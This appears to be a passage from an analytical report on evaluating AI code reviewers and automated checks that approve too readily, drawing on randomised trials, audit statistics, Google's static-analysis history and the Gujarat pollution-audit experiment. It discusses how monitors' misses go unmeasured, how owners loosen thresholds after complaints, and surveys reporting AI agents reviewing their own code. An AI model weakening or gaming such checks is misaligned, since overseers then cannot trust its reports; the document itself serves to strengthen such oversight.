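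### Switching it off at random

To measure the whole effect, including those responses, a team can switch the reviewer off for a random share of its work and compare how many defects get through with and without it. Because the split is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. This avoids the problem with Intercom's revert rates, where easy and difficult changes went to different approvers.

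The comparison needs many items to be conclusive. In the audit example, about 1.8% of items are defective. If authors properly repair everything the reviewer rightly blocks, 1.0% of items are still defective when they go out. A trial would need about 3,350 items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and auditors would have to find every defect in those items. If the team counted only incidents, and one in ten missed defects caused an incident, the trial would need about 34,000 items in each group.

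The experiment also does harm if the reviewer works. Skipping review for 3,350 items would let through about 27 extra defects, and skipping it for 34,000 would let through about 270. The users affected haven't agreed to take part. But the unreviewed group avoids the false blocks, the delay and the cost of the reviews. Doctors accept a similar trade-off in clinical trials when nobody knows whether a treatment helps, but they don't withhold a treatment that earlier evidence already supports.

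That principle suggests trying planted defects and audits first. If the reviewer catches almost nothing in these, a trial without it does little harm and may confirm that the team can do without it. If it catches nearly half of all defects, withholding it is hard to justify for anything that can lose data or money. For small changes that are easy to undo, with tests and human review still in place, what the team learns may well be worth a few extra bugs. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting files is a poor candidate for such a trial, and a team should test it in a copy of the system instead.

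Some variants of the trial reduce the harm. A team that is just introducing a reviewer can give it to different groups of developers in random order, so that nobody loses protection they already had. A team can also hold the unreviewed work until auditors have read it, which is slow but keeps the extra defects away from users. Either way, the team should set a level of damage at which the trial stops.

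Pogorelec's account of AI code review on GitHub's 1.4 million pull requests mentions neither random assignment nor a group without review, so it can't be used to estimate how many defects would have got through without Copilot. OpenAI's evidence from daily use also lacks an unreviewed group, so better coding models could have caused the fall in later bug fixes that Trębacz and colleagues report.

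### When auditors disagree

All these designs assume that someone can tell whether approved work is defective. That is usually possible when a program gives a wrong answer, but competent people disagree about missing safeguards and whether code will be hard to maintain. The engineering manager and blogger Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, calls code review "subjective work presented with the illusion of objectivity".

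Companies have had trouble extracting correct answers from old reviews. DeepSource found the reviews too noisy, because reviewers contradicted each other and one team's critical problem was acceptable to another. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, built a separate benchmark that is also called ReviewBench. Many of the raw comments were questions or minor quibbles, so LangChain filtered them with a model and checked the rest by hand.

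An auditor's mistakes matter more when defects are rare. In the audit of 300 approved items, an auditor who wrongly flagged 1% of sound items would report about three defects even if there were none. An auditor who overlooked half of the real defects would have found three out of six, and the true catch rate would be 29% instead of 45%. In Mahmud's hardware benchmark, six faulty labels produced half of the apparent misses, even though the code had a complete specification.

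Two auditors who work separately can expose both kinds of mistake. They should agree on a written definition of a defect before they start, and they shouldn't know what the reviewer decided, which is easiest if the team mixes some blocked items in with the approved ones. They should settle disagreements with evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail, rather than by a vote. In an example from GitHub that Pogorelec retells, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but opening another file showed that the code already handled that case.

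The overlap between the auditors' findings can also be used to estimate how many defects both of them missed. Suppose they read the same 2,000 approved items and, after settling their disagreements, one has found 14 real defects and the other 10, with 7 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's 14. If that auditor finds half of all defects, the 10 must come from a total of about 20, or 3 more than the 17 they found between them. This is Mills's seeding formula again, with the first auditor's finds in place of the planted errors. The reviewer's catch rate would be 54% based on the first auditor's count alone, but it is 45% based on the corrected total.

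A simple agreement rate would have hidden the problem. These two auditors gave the same verdict on 1,990 of the 2,000 items (99.5%), even though only 7 of the 17 known defects were spotted by both.

The estimate is too low if both auditors tend to miss the same defects, which is likely if they have the same training or are copies of one model. The journalist 송 (2026) reports in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* that GitHub saw diminishing returns from repeating the same reviewer after the third run. A team that uses a model as one auditor should therefore choose one from a different company than the reviewer, and the other auditor should be a person who knows the project.

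## Why organisations tolerate checks that only approve

Planting defects or auditing approvals takes fairly little effort and can reveal that a reviewer approves everything. Many teams do neither, partly because false blocks are much easier to notice than missed defects. An author whose sound change is blocked finds out the same day and complains, but nobody objects to an approved defect until it causes trouble, which may take months or never happen.

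Reviewer A, from the earlier example, caught 160 of 200 defects and falsely blocked 49 sound items. Suppose its owner responds to complaints by requiring more evidence for a block, and the reviewer then falsely blocks 20 items but catches only 120 defects. At one hour per false block and 20 hours per missed defect, the change saves 29 hours and loses 800. But the owner gets 29 fewer complaints straight away. If one in ten missed defects causes an incident, there will be four extra incidents spread over the following months, and few people would trace them to the new setting.

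The usual measurements have the same bias. According to *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, companies commonly judge a code check by how often its findings lead to a change, because they don't know which defects their code contains. This measure penalises false alarms but not missed defects.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers. 30% said their organisations tracked how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) their AI tools used. Only 22% said they tracked defects that reached production, and 24% said they tracked no review metrics.

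### OpenAI's formula for a useful finding

Some leniency is deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a lower catch rate for OpenAI's code reviewer because people bypass a system that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to raise a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, that is, if this sum is positive:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

A finding is worth raising when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*). In this formula, *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* is the cost a correct finding saves, *V* is the cost of having a person verify the finding, and *F* is the damage a false alarm does.

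Suppose a reviewer has ten possible findings: two are 90% likely to be correct, three are 50% likely and five are 10% likely. On average, 3.8 of the ten are real defects. How many it should raise depends on what a defect costs:

| | Costly defects | Cheap defects |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by a correct finding (*S*) | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Verification (*V*) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Damage from a false alarm (*F*) | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
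| Raise a finding if *p* is above | 4.8% | 57% |
| Findings raised | 10 | 2 |
| Real defects among them, on average | 3.8 | 1.8 |

When missed defects do little harm, the reviewer should leave out eight of its ten findings, even though those eight include more than half of the real defects. A low catch rate can therefore result from a sensible calculation.

The calculation depends on whose time it includes. Both columns could describe the same bug if people lose 20 hours to it in total, but 19 of those hours fall on customers or another team. A team that counts only its own time would use the right-hand column and choose a much more lenient reviewer than its customers would want.

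The damage from a false alarm, *F*, is also hard to measure, because it includes the later findings that an annoyed developer ignores. If *F* is five hours instead of 45 minutes, a finding about a serious defect needs to be at least 21% likely to be correct, and the five least certain findings fall below that threshold. An owner who wants fewer objections can justify a higher threshold by assuming a high *F*.

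OpenAI sets the opposite priority for the automatic checks it uses when training models to write code. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. No developer has to read the alarms, so *V* and much of *F* disappear. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both purposes.

### Noisy checks before AI

Software companies had already learned how quickly people give up on noisy checks when they used static analysis, in which a program looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to make one such tool, FindBugs, part of developers' routine. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs were too minor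 to fix. A later version posted warnings during code review, but Google dropped it in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the results.

Google then set stricter limits on false alarms. It calls a finding an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, so a report of a real bug counts as a false alarm if nobody understands it. Checks that stop code from compiling must have no effective false positives, while those that only comment during code review are allowed up to 10%. The formula gives a similar rule because a false block does more damage than a mistaken comment.

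Tricorder, the platform that shows these comments at Google, has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser exceeds 10%, the Tricorder team disables it until its authors improve it. Developers' reactions are an imperfect guide to accuracy. About once a week, someone complained that a particular check was wrong, but the check was right each time. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the check's message.

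Coverity sold a bug-finding tool, and when more than about 30% of the tool's reports were false, customers started to ignore the true ones as well. Customers could also object to better detection. One had fixed about 1,200 of some 2,400 reported errors when a new version of the tool reported 3,600, and the manager in charge was furious. Some companies that used the tool to decide whether software was ready to ship refused to upgrade it shortly before a release.

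People tolerate false positives when the bugs are serious enough. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, noticed that some groups of developers had come to accept high rates of them, at least in some fields. This also fits the formula, because a large *S* makes even doubtful findings worth checking.

Google's rules limit false alarms but set no minimum catch rate. That is reasonable for Tricorder, which only comments on changes, because a colleague still has to approve a change when the tool finds nothing wrong. If an AI reviewer's approval replaces the colleague's, it also needs to be tested for missed problems, and a company that judges it only by false alarms won't have such a test.

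### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on why checks approve too much comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

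Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, and the rest, chosen at random, had a reformed one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
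3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors there did not expect it. Combining the results for all pollutants gives these approximate figures:

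| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Highest possible catch rate | 35% | 86% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row shows the violations that auditors reported divided by those that the engineers found. This ratio is an upper limit on the share that auditors caught, just as a block rate divided by the base rate is an upper limit on a reviewer's catch rate. Under the usual system, auditors caught at most about a third of violations. For particles in boiler emissions, they reported 7% of readings as over the limit when the true figure was 59%, so they caught at most 12%. Day-to-day changes in pollution would make some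 pairs of readings differ even with honest auditors, but in both directions. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for particles fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme.

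Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with reformed audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Capping a few very high readings at plants under the usual system reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

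The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but other changes between the two years could also have contributed.

### What carries over to a model

An AI reviewer isn't paid and doesn't need to win the next contract, but its owner chooses the prompt, the threshold and the vendor. OpenAI's reviewer, for example, accepts instructions that range from raising only the most critical and certain problems to raising as many as possible. A team under pressure to ship can use such instructions to get fewer objections. Vendors may also have a reason to be lenient, since a customer who finds one reviewer annoying can buy another. The Gujarat experiment makes such leniency plausible but can't show that it has affected any AI product.

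The first two parts of the reform suggest that someone outside the team whose work is under review could choose the reviewer and its threshold, and that a central budget could pay for it, so that the team saves no money from a lighter review. The repeat measurements carry over most directly, as random audits of approved work. Pay for accuracy would have to go to people, such as the manager responsible for the reviewer, or to the vendor. It should depend on false blocks as well as misses, or it would reward blocking everything.

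AI reviewers differ from the auditors in Gujarat mainly in ability. The auditors could measure pollution correctly, and mostly did so once they had a reason to. A model may approve defective work because it can't detect the defect, and changing its owner's incentives will fix that only if the owner then replaces the model or gives it better information. Planted defects can help show whether the problem is ability or incentives. If the reviewer catches many more of them with a stricter prompt, and its false blocks rise much less, the owner's choice of prompt was at fault.

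Making a reviewer's findings more accurate may also change very little if a team can ignore them without consequences. The dirtiest plants had a reason to respond to accurate reports because the regulator could shut them down.

### Checks that reassure

By the time of the experiment, Gujarat's audit system had run for more than a decade, although regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that its audits were unreliable. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) offers one explanation for why such systems last. Power traces the spread of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. He argues that many audits examine records and procedures instead of the work itself, so they can reassure outsiders while revealing little about quality.

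An automated reviewer's approval lets a company tell customers or regulators that every change has been reviewed, which is true even if the reviewer never blocks anything. A company that only wants to offer this reassurance has no reason to measure what the reviewer misses, and a bad result would make the reassurance harder to give.

However, many checks do change the work. In early 2018, reviewers at Google clicked "Please fix" on Tricorder's findings more than 5,000 times a day, and authors applied about 3,000 of its automatic fixes a day. Developers clicked "Not useful" only about 250 times a day. In Gujarat, audits had been close to a ritual, but they led plants to pollute less after the auditors' incentives changed. Power's argument therefore works better as a warning about how a check can fail than as a description of all checks.

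It is also hard to test, because a check can reassure people and catch defects at the same time. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power responds to critics who wanted him to explain more clearly how the effects he described persist and change. He proposes a model in which keeping an audit trail gradually shapes the organisation that keeps it. A more practical test for an AI reviewer is whether its owner would change or remove it after poor audit results.

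### What developers report

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said they had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. Another 42% applied their standards inconsistently, and 42% left the matter to each team.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate reviewer and so benefits from worries about agents that review their own code. In the same survey, 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it, so the 47% doesn't mean that people have stopped reading. However, 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail.

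The survey also suggests that organisations check their AI reviewers unevenly. According to Kerner, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. This exposes false alarms but not problems the reviewer missed. Responsibility for those misses is also unclear. If one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents said the person who requested the change is accountable for how it behaves, while only 14% chose the person who approved it.

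*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study at a single software company, with interviews of 24 developers and a survey of 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. For speed, 68% reported an improvement and 11% a decline.

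Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of developers and easier for 22%. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people are the most likely to use it. About 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that, at least half the time, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. One interviewee said colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

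A team in this position has good reason to welcome a reviewer that approves quickly and to resent one that objects often. In the survey, 11% of those asked about ways to improve AI review had scaled it back after negative feedback, or seen others do so. One interviewee let a review bot post comments by itself until colleagues complained that it was too wordy. Because of those complaints, he now runs it privately and sifts through its findings first, which may well be an improvement.

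More than half of these developers (54%) said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. They could notice this because they were reading the same code, and they will notice fewer misses if they read less of it. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

These are opinions from one company, and only about 9% of the developers surveyed gave usable answers. Newman and colleagues did not measure how many defects the reviews caught, so the 78% who reported better reviews may be right or may only feel more confident. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, 62.5% of respondents described checking AI-written changes more deeply, for example by running the code themselves or testing unusual cases.

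### When leniency is reasonable

A lenient reviewer can be worthwhile as one safeguard among several. Suppose tests catch 70% of defects and colleagues catch half of the rest, so 15% get through. An AI reviewer that catches 30% of the defects reaching it, independently of the other checks, reduces this to 10.5%. If it rarely blocks sound work, organisations have little reason to object to it.

The benefit depends on the other safeguards staying as strong as before. If colleagues read less carefully because they trust the AI reviewer, and catch a quarter of the defects instead of half, 15.8% get through. The team would then be slightly worse off than without the reviewer.

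Strict gates also fail when people bypass them. A reviewer that catches 90% of defects in the changes it reviews stops only 36% of all defects if people bypass it for 60% of changes. One that catches 50% stops 47.5% if they bypass it for 5%. Both figures assume that bypassed changes are as likely to be defective as the others. If a gate demands attention too often, users may also start approving nearly every prompt. An owner who uses this argument to defend a lenient gate should know the actual bypass rate, because the same argument can excuse any amount of leniency.

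The case for leniency is strongest for changes that can do little harm and are easy to undo. Google's engineers can release a corrected version of an online service fairly easily, so a missed defect does less damage. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have to send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill gave no defect rates, but a company that counts defects and responds to them can correct a policy that is too lenient.

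### Telling a reasoned threshold from neglect

A stated preference for leniency, like Cloudflare's bias toward approval, is a deliberate choice but not necessarily the right one. One way to check is to use OpenAI's formula to calculate how much time a correct finding must save to justify the reviewer's threshold. If a reviewer raises only findings that are at least 95% likely to be correct, then with the table's figures for verification and false alarms, that threshold makes sense only if a correct finding saves about 18 minutes. An owner who thinks catching a typical defect saves a day of work has set the threshold too high.

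This calculation needs the accuracy of the least certain findings that the reviewer still raises. The average accuracy of all findings would be too high, because it includes findings that are almost certainly right. The owner can estimate the accuracy of the borderline findings by having people check a sample of them. A model's own confidence score is not enough unless someone has tested it against real outcomes.

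The threshold's history also helps show whether its owner has a reasoned policy. Such an owner should have estimated the miss rate from audits or planted defects, and decided in advance what rate would be too high. The threshold should differ between, say, payment code and internal documentation. If audits found too many misses, the owner should have tightened it at least once. If the owner has relaxed it after every wave of complaints and never counted the misses, that is good evidence of neglect, even if the current setting happens to be right.
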